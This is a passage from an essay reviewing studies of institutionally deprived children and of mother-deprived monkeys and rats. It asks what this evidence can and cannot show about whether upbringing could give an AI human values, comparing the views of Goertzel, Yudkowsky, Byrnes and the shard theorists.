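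The women filled in standard questionnaires on mental health and self-esteem, and said whether they had ever sought professional help for anxiety, depression or similar problems. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of 5,115 British women of about the same age who had not been adopted, or those of 50 who had been adopted within Britain. More than 97 per cent of each group had somebody to confide in. Neither a woman's age at adoption nor anything recorded about her orphanage predicted how she was doing in midlife.

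A sample of 72 would usually be enough to detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation from the comparison group of 5,115, so the orphanages are unlikely to have done severe lasting harm to the mental health of most of these women. However, the 27 women who were traced but did not take part may have been doing worse. The study also provides little evidence about the problems that seemed typical of Romania, because it did not test for over-friendliness or autistic-like behaviour. Even a girl who wandered off with strangers at four might have grown out of it by 45.

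The absence of men is a more serious limitation, because a study of women could miss harm that occurs mainly in men. In the Bucharest trial, the effect of foster care on callousness was clearest in boys, and among the Dutch adoptees only the men were more depressed.

Information about the early care was also limited. The researchers had to judge the quality of care in the orphanages decades later, from reports that visiting childcare officers had written for administrative purposes. For the adoptive homes, they relied on the women's memories. Women who remembered their adoptive parents as cold had poorer mental health. A cold home may have done lasting harm, or depressed people may remember their childhoods as colder than they were.

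### Changing the staff in St Petersburg

A better method is to change the care inside an institution and leave the rest unchanged. A Russian and American team did this in St Petersburg's "baby homes", which had adequate food and medical care but constantly changing and rather distant staff. In one home the team trained the caregivers to be warmer and more responsive, and reorganised the groups so that each child had fewer caregivers and saw them more often. A second home got only the training, and a third got neither change.

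*Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children* lists the kinds of reorganisation that projects like this have tried, including fewer children per caregiver, a main caregiver for each child, and a daily "family time" when staff and children are together without interruptions.

The combination of training and reorganisation worked well, and *Improving care quality and preventing maltreatment in institutional care* reports benefits up to six years later. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues note that the longer children in the St Petersburg study stayed in the institution, the more they gained cognitively, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. They also say that comprehensive projects of this kind seem to improve physical growth as well as behaviour. Better rations are an unlikely explanation for these gains, since the food was already adequate. But a caregiver with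 fewer babies may feed each of them more, so we cannot be sure the children were eating the same amount as before.

This is good evidence that relationships with caregivers affect development even when children have enough food and medicine. It is less clear which part of the relationship matters. The reorganisation gave children both more stable caregivers and smaller groups, and better-trained staff presumably talked to the children more. Comparing the home that got both training and reorganisation with the home that got only training gives a rough idea of what the reorganisation added. But with only one home in each condition, a gifted director or a measles outbreak could produce the same difference. The team also had not assigned children to the homes at random.

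The children also came and went. *Research, Practice, and Policy Perspectives on Issues of Children* warns that as many as half the children in an orphanage may leave in a year, often through adoption, so those who stay long enough to benefit fully may not be typical. In St Petersburg, about 30 per cent had come from their own families, relatives or foster care instead of straight from a hospital, and the average age on arrival was 6.4 months. Some of these children had therefore already had a stable caregiver in their first few months, unlike nearly all the Romanian adoptees, while others may have had the worst experiences of their lives before they arrived.

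### Did the Romanian patterns appear anywhere else?

In a 2017 review, Woodhouse, Miah and Rutter argued that quasi-autism and social disinhibition appeared only after the global deprivation of the Romanian orphanages. Children in London, Athens and Hong Kong also grew up with changing staff but, on the reviewers' reading, showed neither pattern. If so, the lack of a stable caregiver is not enough to cause either one, and something more would be needed, such as hunger, extreme lack of stimulation, or all of these at once.

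The argument is fairly convincing for quasi-autism. At the ERA rate of about 9 per cent, about six of Tizard's 65 children should have had it, and an experienced psychologist is unlikely to have overlooked six children with marked autistic-like behaviour. Milder cases could have escaped notice, however, because the standard interviews that the ERA team used did not exist in the early 1970s. The sample was also too small to rule out a low rate. If 2 per cent of children in such nurseries developed quasi-autism, more than a quarter of samples of 65 would contain no cases.

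The London children did show social disinhibition. They were over-friendly to strangers at four and a half and still were at eight. Kay, Green and Sharma (2016), in *Disinhibited Attachment Disorder in UK Adopted Children During Middle Childhood*, explain that the original criteria for attachment disorders drew on Tizard's study of these children, including its description of some as indiscriminately sociable, attention-seeking and clingy. Since the disorder was first described in well-fed London children, it is unlikely to occur only in Romanian ones.

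Outside London, Goldfarb had also described "over-friendliness" in children from the New York institutions, according to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*. Children who do not live in institutions can show disinhibited behavior too. *Social competencies of children with disinhibited social engagement disorder* describes a study of 153 high-risk British adolescents from the community, of whom 89 had disinhibited symptoms.

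Woodhouse, Miah and Rutter could reply that being friendly to strangers is not the same as being disinhibited. The ERA interviews also covered intrusive questions and missed social boundaries, so a four-year-old who runs up to show a visitor her new shoes might count as over-friendly in London without meeting the ERA standard. Gunnar and Reid have some evidence that the distinction matters. Children who increasingly touched and cuddled strangers in the first years after adoption were more likely to develop the disorder, and this predicted it better than how readily they engaged strangers from a distance.

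Measures differ even within the London study. The summary of Tizard's book describes all the children as over-friendly, while Zeanah counts ten of the 26 who stayed in the nurseries as indiscriminate. The stricter standard seems to be whether a child preferred familiar people at all. Ten is still a large proportion, and these children sought attention from near-strangers as readily as from their own nurses, which is very close to what the ERA team meant by disinhibition. Different measures may therefore explain why Romania looked unique, and they are not evidence that it was.

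Conditions in the institutions probably made a difference too. Disinhibition may have been more severe in Romania, or taken less time to develop. *Research, Practice, and Policy Perspectives on Issues of Children* reports that children seem to escape lasting effects if they are adopted early enough, with the cutoff ranging from about six to 24 months, depending partly on how bad the institution was. We would expect this pattern if a missing caregiver does some harm everywhere and hunger, illness and boredom make it worse.

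The same behaviour may also have more than one cause. *Disinhibited social engagement and reactive attachment behaviours in children* (2026) studied children whom doctors were assessing for fetal alcohol damage. Children neglected past the age of two were more likely to go off with a stranger, and so were those with poor self-control. Only poor self-control predicted asking strangers intrusive questions. A well-fed child might therefore be too friendly because they had no stable caregiver, and another child because of brain damage. Many Romanian adoptees could have had both problems, which would make them look like a distinct group.

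### Little of this concerns values

None of the four main studies tested guilt, sharing or moral judgement. The Hong Kong questionnaires were about the women's own wellbeing. The St Petersburg project mainly measured growth, general development and relationships with caregivers. Simply Psychology's summary of the London study does report that children who stayed in institutions had less empathy at eight than the adopted children, but it is weak evidence because it does not explain how empathy was measured.

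Aggression is the outcome in this research most relevant to values. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues report high scores for externalising problems, such as aggression, in 15 per cent of children in the general population, about 20 per cent of those from less depriving institutions and 35 per cent of those from globally depriving ones. If these groups were comparable, living in an institution with decent physical care would add only about five percentage points, and global deprivation would add another 15. That would suggest that a missing caregiver alone does not explain most of the increase.

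They are not very comparable, though. Children adopted from Russia and Eastern Europe tend to have more behaviour problems than those adopted from China or Korea, and drinking in pregnancy is one possible reason. Adoptive parents also differ in what they regard as bad behaviour. Where the children came from and who rated them could explain part of the 15 points.

There is better evidence that most of these children have trouble becoming attached to anybody while they live in institutions. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues combined six studies and found that 17 per cent of the children in institutions were securely attached to their favourite caregiver, compared with 62 per cent of children in ordinary families. Nearly three-quarters of the children in institutions had a disorganised attachment, in which a child shows no consistent way of seeking comfort when upset.

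This is usually not permanent, although Goldfarb and others expected it to be if a child reached the age of two without a family. Gunnar and Reid describe a study of children adopted from institutions between 18 months and three years old. Within seven to nine months, 90 per cent had fully formed an attachment to their new parent, and 69 per cent appeared securely attached. In London, about 80 per cent of adoptive parents described a mutual attachment, compared with seven of the 13 parents who had taken their own children back.

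This counts against the strongest version of Bowlby's claim, that a child without a mother in the early years may lose the capacity to care for people, but only if becoming attached to someone is the same as caring about them, which it may not be. A two-year-old who screams when his mother leaves the room and settles when she picks him up is securely attached, but he mainly wants something from her. Whether he will mind, at ten, that she is tired and unhappy is a separate question. Researchers could study it in children from well-run institutions, using much the same methods that others have used with maltreated children and the children of migrant workers.

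## What do animals raised with food but without mothers add?

Laboratory experiments can come close to changing one thing at a time, whereas orphanages always differ in several ways. Researchers can control how much milk each animal gets, take away its mother, and then give back something she would have provided, such as touch. They also decide which animals lose their mothers, so separation does not result from the parents' poverty or poor health, as it can for children.

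Equal feeding matters because malnutrition disturbs social behaviour in animals too. In *Abnormal social development of protein-malnourished rhesus monkeys*, Zimmerman, Steere and colleagues (1972) found that monkeys short of protein responded less when other monkeys approached them. If researchers took monkeys from their mothers and also fed them badly, they would face the ERA team's problem of separating the effects of missing care from those of poor nutrition.

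### Why it helps to put one thing back

Suppose that rats raised by their mothers later carry eight out of ten stray pups back to the nest, while rats raised on artificial milk without mothers carry back only two. A mother provides milk, warmth, touch, smell and a nest full of siblings, so losing any of these could be responsible. Now suppose that motherless rats carry back seven pups if somebody stroked them regularly when they were small. Stroking is then enough to prevent most of the deficit, even though everything else is still missing. Brain damage from the artificial milk would be an unlikely explanation, because stroking would not make up for bad milk.

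This would not show that touch is necessary, since the smell of the nest might work just as well.

The timing of the restored input also matters. Stroking a pup while it is growing up tests whether this prevents the deficit. Giving company to an animal that has already spent its infancy alone tests whether the deficit is permanent. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because a remedy can relieve a problem that its absence didn't cause, as aspirin does with headaches.

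The Bucharest trial also put something back, but a foster family restores nearly everything at once.

### Cloth and wire mothers

In the 1950s most psychologists thought babies become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them. The American psychologist Harry Harlow doubted this. His laboratory had taken more than 60 rhesus monkeys from their mothers within 12 hours of birth and fed them from bottles. They grew heavier and healthier than monkeys raised by their mothers, but they clung to the cloth pads on their cage floors and had tantrums when staff changed the pads.

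*The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes the experiment that followed. Eight newborn monkeys each had two artificial mothers, or surrogates. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Both were warm. Four monkeys got their milk from the cloth surrogate and four from the wire one. Some later accounts, including *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity*, say that only the wire surrogate gave milk, which leaves out the four monkeys fed by the cloth one.

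Both groups spent far more time on the cloth surrogate throughout the 165 days of testing. When a moving toy bear frightened them, they ran to the cloth surrogate regardless of which one had fed them. Other monkeys raised with only a cloth surrogate drank as much milk and gained as much weight as those raised with only a wire one. So food does not explain the attachment. But the experiment mainly shows what a baby monkey wants rather than whether it cares about anyone.

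Another of Harlow's tests is more informative about the effects of early experience. He put four of the eight monkeys in a strange room for three minutes at a time. When the cloth surrogate was there, they explored and kept returning to it, and their scores for crying, crouching and rocking were half what they were without it. Four monkeys who had grown up with no surrogate were just as upset in the room, but the cloth surrogate did not calm them. *Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) reports that four infants who went without a surrogate for about eight months gained less reassurance from it later. Each group had four monkeys, so these results are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that an animal has to learn early to find contact comforting.

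A recent experiment with mice suggests the same. Yoshida, Harauma and colleagues (2026), in *Early-life maternal care is required for the typical development of calming responses*, fed mouse pups by hand for about two weeks and avoided stroking them. The pups gained weight about as well as pups with mothers, and their reflexes were normal. When the researchers then stroked the pups' backs, only those with mothers became drowsy. Stroking also kept down a stress hormone when pups were alone, but again only in those with mothers. Each group had only about five pups. The researchers also did not test hand-fed pups that were stroked from birth, so something other than the lack of touch may explain the difference.

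The hand-fed pups also had about half the normal activity of a gene that helps nerve cells in the hypothalamus to signal. When the researchers reduced this gene's activity in pups with mothers, stroking no longer calmed those pups either. If this is how the effect works, the missing experience caused harm by changing the brain. Missing social input and damage would then be parts of the same explanation, and the question would be how general the damage was. Here it seems to have been fairly narrow, though Yoshida and colleagues accept that hand-rearing may have disrupted other parts of the brain.

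### Alone or with other young monkeys

Harlow's laboratory also kept some monkeys in total isolation, which *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* defines as being unable to see, hear, smell or touch any other monkey. *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) reports that at least six months of total isolation from birth consistently did enormous harm. The monkeys did not play with or groom others, and as adults their sexual behaviour, aggression and mothering were abnormal.

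Monkeys raised without mothers did much better if they had other young monkeys for company. Harlow and Suomi separated four females from their mothers at birth and kept them in a nursery for 30 days. Each then lived with a surrogate and spent two hours a day with the others, which was enough for relatively normal social development. So losing a mother does not by itself produce the behaviour seen after total isolation, even in a species whose infants normally cling to their mothers for months.

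Peers may not replace a mother completely. *Abnormality of anxious behaviors and functional connectivity* compared 14 monkeys raised with peers and 11 raised with their mothers, and found abnormal anxious behaviour in the peer-raised monkeys. However, the mothers and infants lived in groups with an adult male and several other females, so the peer-raised monkeys lacked other adults as well as their mothers.

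### Stroking motherless rats

Rats allow a more precise test because researchers can raise a pup without a mother or littermates. Each pup lives in a cup and receives infusions of milk, and someone strokes it with a paintbrush to imitate a mother's licking. *Physiological changes of growth hormone during lactation in pup rats artificially reared* describes a version in which pups received 45 seconds of stroking five times a day.

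Gonzalez, Lovic and colleagues (2001), in *Intergenerational effects of complete maternal deprivation and replacement stimulation on maternal behavior*, varied how much stroking artificially raised rat pups received. They divided the female pups of each litter among four groups. From day 4 to day 20, two groups stayed with their mothers and two were raised artificially, one with minimal stroking and the other with much more. When the rats were 70 to 100 days old, the researchers mated them and observed how they treated their own pups.

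The artificially reared rats retrieved, licked and crouched over their pups less. They spent more time chasing their tails, digging and climbing. Most of the clear differences were between the rats that received minimal stroking and the rats raised by their mothers. The rats that received more stroking fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group.

The heavily stroked rats' mothering was not significantly worse than that of rats raised with mothers, nor significantly better than that of the barely stroked rats. Stroking could therefore have restored most of the normal behaviour or rather little of it.

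Other experiments suggest that touch helps but is not enough. Gonzalez and Fleming tested young rats soon after day 20, long before they could have litters. All the artificially reared rats showed less activity in brain areas involved in mothering than rats raised by their mothers, and the difference was largest in those that received minimal stroking. In *Maternal and littermate deprivation disrupts maternal behavior and social‐learning of food preference*, Melo, Lovic and colleagues (2006) describe the effect of stroking as a partial reversal, and found that touch, the smell of the nest and social rearing could prevent the deficits.

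Ordinary rat mothers also differ in how much they lick their pups, and the pups of mothers who lick little tend to grow up more anxious. *Early life adversity shapes neural circuit function during sensitive postnatal developmental periods* reports that researchers have reversed this by giving such pups to mothers who lick a lot, which makes genes an unlikely explanation. They have also reversed it by stroking the pups with a paintbrush every day. Touch therefore seems to help a pup with a rather neglectful mother more than one with no mother.

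In the experiment by Gonzalez and colleagues, the effects of artificial rearing also passed to the next generation. The artificially reared rats raised their own daughters, who later mothered their pups in the same deficient way. Genes probably do not explain this, since the original groups came from the same litters. The daughters may also have been licked too little, but Gonzalez and colleagues did not test this by having other mothers raise some of them.

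The best evidence against general damage comes from Lévy, Melo and colleagues (2003), in *Complete maternal deprivation affects social, but not spatial, learning in adult rats*. Their artificially reared rats learned spatial tasks as well as rats with mothers did, but were worse at three kinds of social learning:

- They did not distinguish a young rat they had met before from a new one.
- After two weeks away from pups, they were slower to resume mothering.
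- They did not come to prefer a food that a familiar rat had eaten, as rats normally do.

A rat with broad brain damage should have trouble with mazes as well. But rats recognise each other, and learn what others have eaten, largely by smell, so growing up without nest smells could cause some of these failures even if the rats have no wider social deficit. The spatial tasks may also have been too easy to reveal a mild general problem. These rats had been stroked too, so their failures are another sign that stroking does not replace everything a mother provides.

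### Younger companions for isolated monkeys

Harlow and Suomi tried several kinds of company for monkeys that had spent their first six months in total isolation. They thought an isolated monkey needed contact with an animal that would not attack it and a companion that knew how to play.

| Company after isolation | Safe contact? | Skilled playmates? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal monkeys of the same age | No | Yes | Limited play, between the isolates only |
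| Cloth surrogates, then other isolates | Yes | No | Less disturbed behaviour, but clumsy play |
| Normal monkeys three months younger | Yes | Yes | Nearly normal behaviour |

The younger companions were the four females who had grown up with surrogates and each other. The females were three months old, and the four isolates were six-month-old males. For the first month, each male spent two hours a day, three days a week, with one female. Over the next 20 weeks, the researchers increasingly put them together in a playroom in groups of two males and two females.

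At first the males huddled in a corner, and the females came over and clung to them. In the cages, the males were clinging to the females in return within a week and playing within two weeks. They took longer to do this in the playroom. By the age of one, the males explored, moved about and played almost as much as the females, and had nearly stopped rocking and clasping themselves.

The males' improvement is strong evidence that the deficit was not fixed. Isolated monkeys generally do not improve without treatment, so the males are unlikely to have grown out of it. Harlow and Suomi also chose younger companions because they expected this to work, rather than explaining the success afterwards. But the three kinds of company were tested in separate experiments, and with four isolates in a group, a couple of unusually resilient ones could make a big difference to the results.

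The result also changes what we should conclude when an animal does not recover. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)* describes a study by Novak and Harlow in which monkeys improved even after a year of isolation. In earlier work, monkeys isolated for a year had shown no recovery with companions of their own age. *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments* reports the earlier view that deprivation lasting more than 90 days did irreversible harm. The earlier monkeys may have failed to recover because they had the wrong company. Similarly, the social problems that last for decades in some Romanian adoptees may be permanent damage, or they may be problems that an ordinary loving family does not treat.

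Recovery does not prove that the isolated monkeys were undamaged. Someone who learns to speak again after a stroke still has dead brain tissue. Harlow and Suomi did not examine the monkeys' brains, and they reported on the monkeys at about one year of age, when they were too young to show whether they would mate, fight or raise infants normally.

The males' play also gives a hint about how the company worked. Young male monkeys usually wrestle and pretend to bite, while females chase each other with little contact. By the end the males mostly played in the male way, which they could not have copied from their companions. Company may have allowed an existing tendency to develop, or they may have worked it out by playing with each other.

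### From monkeys and rats to people

A monkey alone in a chamber is probably frightened as well as lonely, and company relieves both. We therefore cannot tell from the recovery whether the males had missed practice with other monkeys or had been too afraid to use abilities they already had. Gonzalez and colleagues partly addressed this in rats by measuring how emotional the adults were. Early rearing still predicted mothering after they adjusted for emotionality, but adjusting for a possible mediator can be misleading here, as it can with IQ.

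The comparison animals were not normal either, since the females whose behaviour set the standard for the isolated males also had no mothers and lived in cages. No experiment can remove all care from a baby mammal, because people have to feed it and keep it warm, and how they do so may affect it. In two of the kinds of mice that Yoshida and colleagues tried to raise, every animal died within about a week.

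Many of these experiments were small, and researchers are unlikely to repeat the ones on monkeys. *Longitudinal effects of early psychosocial deprivation on macaque executive function* notes that new separations of infant monkeys from their mothers are now largely prohibited. Its 21 monkeys came from an American centre that had closed.

Species also differ in what they need. Monkeys are more mature at birth than human babies and grow up faster, so six months alone is a much larger part of a monkey's childhood than of a human's. Rats are weaned at about three weeks and rely heavily on smell. A human child might need conversation, which monkeys and rats can't be deprived of because they never have it.

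How animals treat their young is the behaviour that looks most like a value. Arling and Harlow (1967), in *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys*, found that females who had grown up without mothers or early contact with peers were distinctly deficient as mothers. Harlow and Suomi report that such females ignored or abused their first babies, and that several killed them. But some babies kept trying to cling, and from about the fourth month those who succeeded were punished less than the babies of normal mothers. Mothers who had come to accept a first baby also treated later ones adequately or well.

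The mothers who improved may have been less disturbed to begin with, or may have had more persistent babies. Even so, a female who attacked her baby in its first month and nursed it in its fifth had evidently not lost the ability to look after it. She may have been afraid of being touched and got used to it. A human mother who was afraid to hold her baby might still care very much what happened to it. These experiments could not distinguish her from a mother who did not care.

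## What can an argument about AI borrow from this evidence?

The research on deprived children could support two opposite conclusions about AI. One is that values depend on upbringing, so an AI that nobody brings up will lack them, and an AI with the right upbringing might acquire them. The other is that an AI without innate human drives would never come to care about people, however lovingly they treated it. This second conclusion rests on how much of human nature these children keep. For example, most children adopted from institutions become attached to their new parents within a year, which suggests that attachment comes mostly from innate drives.

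Writers on AI have defended both conclusions, but mostly on grounds other than this evidence. The steps from the orphanage studies to claims about AI are therefore largely inferences, which we can test but should not attribute to those writers.

### AI as a child to raise

The alignment problem is the difficulty of building an AI whose goals match what people want. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* points out that parents have always faced a version of it. They have to raise intelligent, independent beings who share their values but can also revise or reject them. Caregivers somehow manage this, so AI developers might be able to learn from them.

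Ben Goertzel gives upbringing a larger role in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his reply to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He calls future AIs our "mind children" and thinks the most important task is to raise them well. Their early learning experiences would depend on what people used them for, and he would prefer education, health care and science to war or profit. But he also expects these AIs to start out with some version of human values, so upbringing would not have to supply all of them.

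Goertzel also argues that good values tend to come with intelligence, since mammals are both smarter and more compassionate than reptiles. This is weak evidence, because mammals also feed and guard their young, which most reptiles do not, and that difference rather than intelligence could explain their compassion. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and good values among people either. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12: two paths forward*, last revised in January 2026, he contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was brilliant and apparently kind, with the physicist William Shockley, whom he considers brilliant but not kind.

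*Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, agrees with the book that an AI is more like a child to raise than an enemy to contain, but disagrees about who the parents are. This complicates the comparison, because a child usually has one or two parents, whereas an AI has developers, a huge body of training data and perhaps millions of users. It is unclear which of these would correspond to a stable caregiver.

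*Nature < Nurture for AIs* makes a different argument for experience, one that does not involve parents. It treats values as a kind of concept and suggests that the pressures that lead different minds to similar concepts may also lead them to similar values. On this view, octopuses advanced enough to invent the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, would have fairly human values. Most octopuses grow up without parents. So if this argument is right, a mind needs the right kind of world to learn from but may not need a mother, which is very different from Bowlby's claim.

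### Why a loving home may not be enough

The best-known argument on the other side is Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). It is named after a science fiction story in which a captain pries a lever off an alien ship that can pass through asteroids and carries it to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky thinks people who want to raise an AI in a kind family are making the captain's mistake, because kind parents, like the lever, work on a human child through existing machinery, which evolution built.

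Yudkowsky argues that we overlook this machinery because every human baby has it, while upbringing varies from child to child, so we attribute the whole result to upbringing. An animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather may seem to get its fur from the cold, but it needs genes for making the coat and for sensing and responding to the cold. Children who hear a jumble of several languages can develop a new one with a proper grammar, so they must be contributing something that was not in what they heard. By the same argument, upbringing would not supply machinery that an AI lacked, and an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still want that after a happy childhood.

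Yudkowsky cites no research on deprived children. His essay mentions that abused children are more likely than others to abuse their own children, though many grow up to be decent adults. This is weak evidence about deprivation, because an abused child may still have had plenty of conversation and perhaps the care of a kind grandmother.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in an online supplement to their book. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* concludes that a little kindness and a few lectures about the golden rule will not give an AI human morality. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?* adds that an AI encouraged to love its parents would probably end up with something only loosely related to that love. For example, it might care enough about people to keep them alive against their will.

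The lever argument makes a convincing case that kindness will have no effect unless something in the learner responds to it. But it leaves open how much machinery a learner needs and whether that machinery has to resemble ours. In 2008 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would have to write each human response into an AI line by line. Language models instead pick up many human responses by learning to predict what people write. It is unclear whether a model trained this way acquires any concern for people or only learns to sound concerned.

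### Drives and experience together

Byrnes thinks that human values need both innate drives and experience. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view of the brain as two interacting subsystems. The learning subsystem learns from experience, much as an artificial neural network does. The steering subsystem, which Byrnes locates in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and so influences what a person comes to want.

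A loving family supplies only the experience, so Byrnes would not rely on one to make an AI safe. He points out that people have lovingly raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth, and some of these animals later tore somebody's limbs off. A 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues, which he cites, recommends a loving family, but only after engineers have worked out how human social instincts function and installed them in the AI. Byrnes thinks this would probably work, though he doubts the family is necessary.

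Byrnes briefly mentions feral children and a story about a Romanian orphanage as extreme cases in which childhood had a lasting effect. He uses them to qualify his starting assumption that an AI's childhood will not matter much in the long run. He assumes this because an AI that goes on learning will keep changing after it leaves its makers, much as young people drop their parents' habits once they move away. He does not cite the ERA study, the Bucharest trial or any other research on deprivation. An anecdote is nearly good enough for his purpose, because he needs childhood to have only some lasting effect, but it would be useless to somebody who wanted to know which experiences an AI should have.

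Studies of adoption in ordinary families find that children who grow up in the same home are hardly more alike in adult personality than strangers are. Byrnes's *Heritability* (2025) argues that this finding is compatible with orphanages doing lasting harm, because the studies measure what explains the differences between people, and nearly everyone in them had a reasonably normal home.

Such a study can miss a large effect if its cause is rare, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose one child in 1,000 has no stable caregiver, and each of these children grows up three standard deviations less caring than the rest. This enormous effect would add only 0.001 × 0.999 × 3², or about 0.009, to a variance of 1 among the other children, so it would explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in the population. Evidence that ordinary parenting makes little difference therefore does not support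 the claim that children would develop normal values without any parenting.

Byrnes has since become more specific about the drives, proposing in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025) that one he calls Approval Reward underlies much of human morality. It makes us feel good when someone paying attention to us seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. It also responds to approval we only imagine, which is why people can take pride in keeping a rule when nobody is watching.

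Many researchers expect future AI to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Byrnes thinks that such an AI would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers put it in, and that they do not yet know how. His *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, revised in 2025, gives examples of how social instincts might work but does not claim to explain them fully.

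If Approval Reward exists, a baby nobody smiles at would have the drive but would seldom feel its effects. We might then expect children from institutions to care less about what other people think of them. Byrnes does not make this prediction, and there is little evidence for it. The weak stress responses of the Bucharest teenagers in usual care would fit the prediction, but they may have other causes.

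### Values from simple rewards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner also think that genes and experience both matter, but they give genes a simpler role. *Shard theory is it true for humans* (2024) describes their view, put forward in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), that genes provide some crude rewards and each person builds up values by learning from them. A baby who enjoys juice learns to grab the pouch, then to move towards it, and then to work out where it might be. After enough of this learning, the child has something like a lasting desire for juice, although no gene contains information about juice pouches.

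On this view, missing care in orphanages could affect children's values without causing any general damage. A baby whom nobody comforts cannot learn that being with a particular person feels good, so the baby may never come to want that person's company, or perhaps to care about them. This is an inference from the theory, and the piñata game in Bucharest complicates it, because the institutions may have harmed the children's ability to learn from rewards as well as giving them too few of the right ones.

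*Shard theory is it true for humans* objects that Pope and Turner leave out top-down influences, which could make a person's values depend less on the situations in which they first arose. For example, a girl might decide that cheating is wrong in general, and stop cheating at a game where it had always helped her win. If people often acquire values this way, a few years without the right rewards may do less harm than the theory suggests, provided that the child can later think and talk about how to treat people.

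For AI, the shard view is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's. If crude rewards are enough to start from, developers may not have to copy a long list of human instincts. But they would still have to find rewards that lead to concern for people, and the juice example does not show which rewards would do that.

### What an input can do without the drives

Deprivation studies cannot settle this disagreement, and larger or better ones would not either. There are four combinations to consider:

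| | With ordinary social input | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Human drives** | Ordinary children | Deprived children |
| **No human drives** | An AI that somebody raises lovingly | An AI that nobody raises |

The studies compare only the two groups in the top row. Even if they had shown beyond doubt that deprived children lack normal values, that result would fit both the theory that social input produces values by itself and the theory that values require both social input and human drives. The two theories make different predictions about a lovingly raised AI. Studying more orphans could not show which theory is right, because every orphan has human drives.

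At most, then, the studies could show that an input is necessary for a learner that already has human drives. The hope of raising a kind AI depends on that input being sufficient for a learner without those drives, which the studies could never show.

Studies of deprived children could not show that an AI needs social input. People need vitamin C in their food because their bodies cannot make it, but a dog's body can. An AI might likewise acquire human values in a way that children cannot, such as from designers who build them in. Yudkowsky thinks unconditional niceness would be easier to program than niceness that depends on having kind parents, and that anyone who cannot program the first certainly cannot program the second.

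The argument from innate drives has a similar gap. Suppose deprived children had turned out to be just as caring as anyone else. That could mean that only human drives matter, or that either drives or upbringing could be enough for someone to acquire values. An AI without human drives could learn to care from a loving upbringing only if the second explanation is right.

The actual children also don't show what drives can do by themselves, because none of them went entirely without social input. Even in the worst Romanian institutions they saw staff and other children, and those in the ERA study then spent years with adoptive families. If an adopted child becomes attached to her new mother, we learn that her capacity for attachment survived, but not that it would have developed with nobody there. Harlow's monkeys came closer to having no company at all, and they did very badly after six months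 of it.

Evidence about the bottom row has to come from minds without human drives. The wolves and chimpanzees provide some, but they have strong drives of their own, some of which conflict with living in a house. An animal that attacks its keeper shows that a loving home does not override those drives. An AI might have no drive to fight or dominate anyone. Its designers would then have one less problem, but they would still have to find something in it that responds to love.

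### Harm that depends on having a body

Some of the harm to deprived children may have come through hunger, stress hormones or poor brain growth. Any harm that came this way has no bearing on an AI, which does not eat, has no adrenal glands and does not grow. If comforting a baby matters mainly because it ends the baby's fear, an AI that is never frightened might lose nothing by not being comforted.

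*Heritability* lists both childhood malnourishment and being a feral child as clear cases of a bad childhood with lifelong effects. Grouping them is reasonable when the question is whether extreme conditions can harm people, but a conclusion about AI requires separating them, because a computer program can't be malnourished.

Only the harm that came from what the children never had a chance to learn is therefore relevant to AI. That harm may be large, but we can't determine how large from the studies of Romanian children. Deaf children who learned to sign late are better evidence, and they were slow to understand what other people believe. A machine that had never encountered any talk about thoughts and feelings might have similar trouble, but its values could still be good or bad.

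### What carries over and what does not

The methods of this research are more useful for arguments about AI than its findings. Rutter complained that "maternal deprivation" covered too many different experiences, and "raising an AI in a loving family" has the same fault. The phrase could mean long conversations, correction when the AI does something wrong, examples of people being kind to each other, or a lasting relationship with particular people. Someone who thinks an AI needs an upbringing should say which of these it needs.

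Byrnes makes one such distinction, between learning by watching people and learning by interacting with them, and suspects that most of the learning could come from watching. An AI running at 1,000 times human speed could get through twenty years of experience in about a week, but only if it did not have to wait for a person to answer. Developers who insisted on thousands of hours of real conversation would fall behind those who did not. Byrnes suggests that the AI might watch videos instead, with labels showing which characters deserve admiration.

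The studies of institutions do not show whether watching others is enough for children to learn values. Children in the London nurseries could watch adults treat other people kindly, and they still became over-friendly to strangers. This suggests that watching does not replace a stable caregiver in every respect, but over-friendliness is not a measure of values.

Another lesson is to compare a deprived learner with one whose general abilities are equally impaired. An AI that misses some social experience may also end up worse at language or reasoning, and then behave badly because it misunderstands the situation. A fair comparison would be an AI that had lost the same amount of unrelated experience. Matching two AIs on their test scores afterwards would be less reliable, for the same reason that adjusting for IQ can mislead in studies of children.

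An argument about AI should also separate lack of concern from lack of ability. A child who seems not to care may not have noticed that anyone was upset. With AI, the usual mistake may be the opposite one, taking ability as proof of concern. A chatbot can describe exactly how a bereaved person feels and what a good friend would say, and people may conclude that it cares. Its answer demonstrates the ability, which many of the Romanian adoptees found difficult, but is only weak evidence of concern.

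Some well-known results should not carry over at all without separate evidence from AI systems:

- **The threshold at about six months.** Whatever causes it in human infants, it does not correspond to any particular point in the training of an AI.
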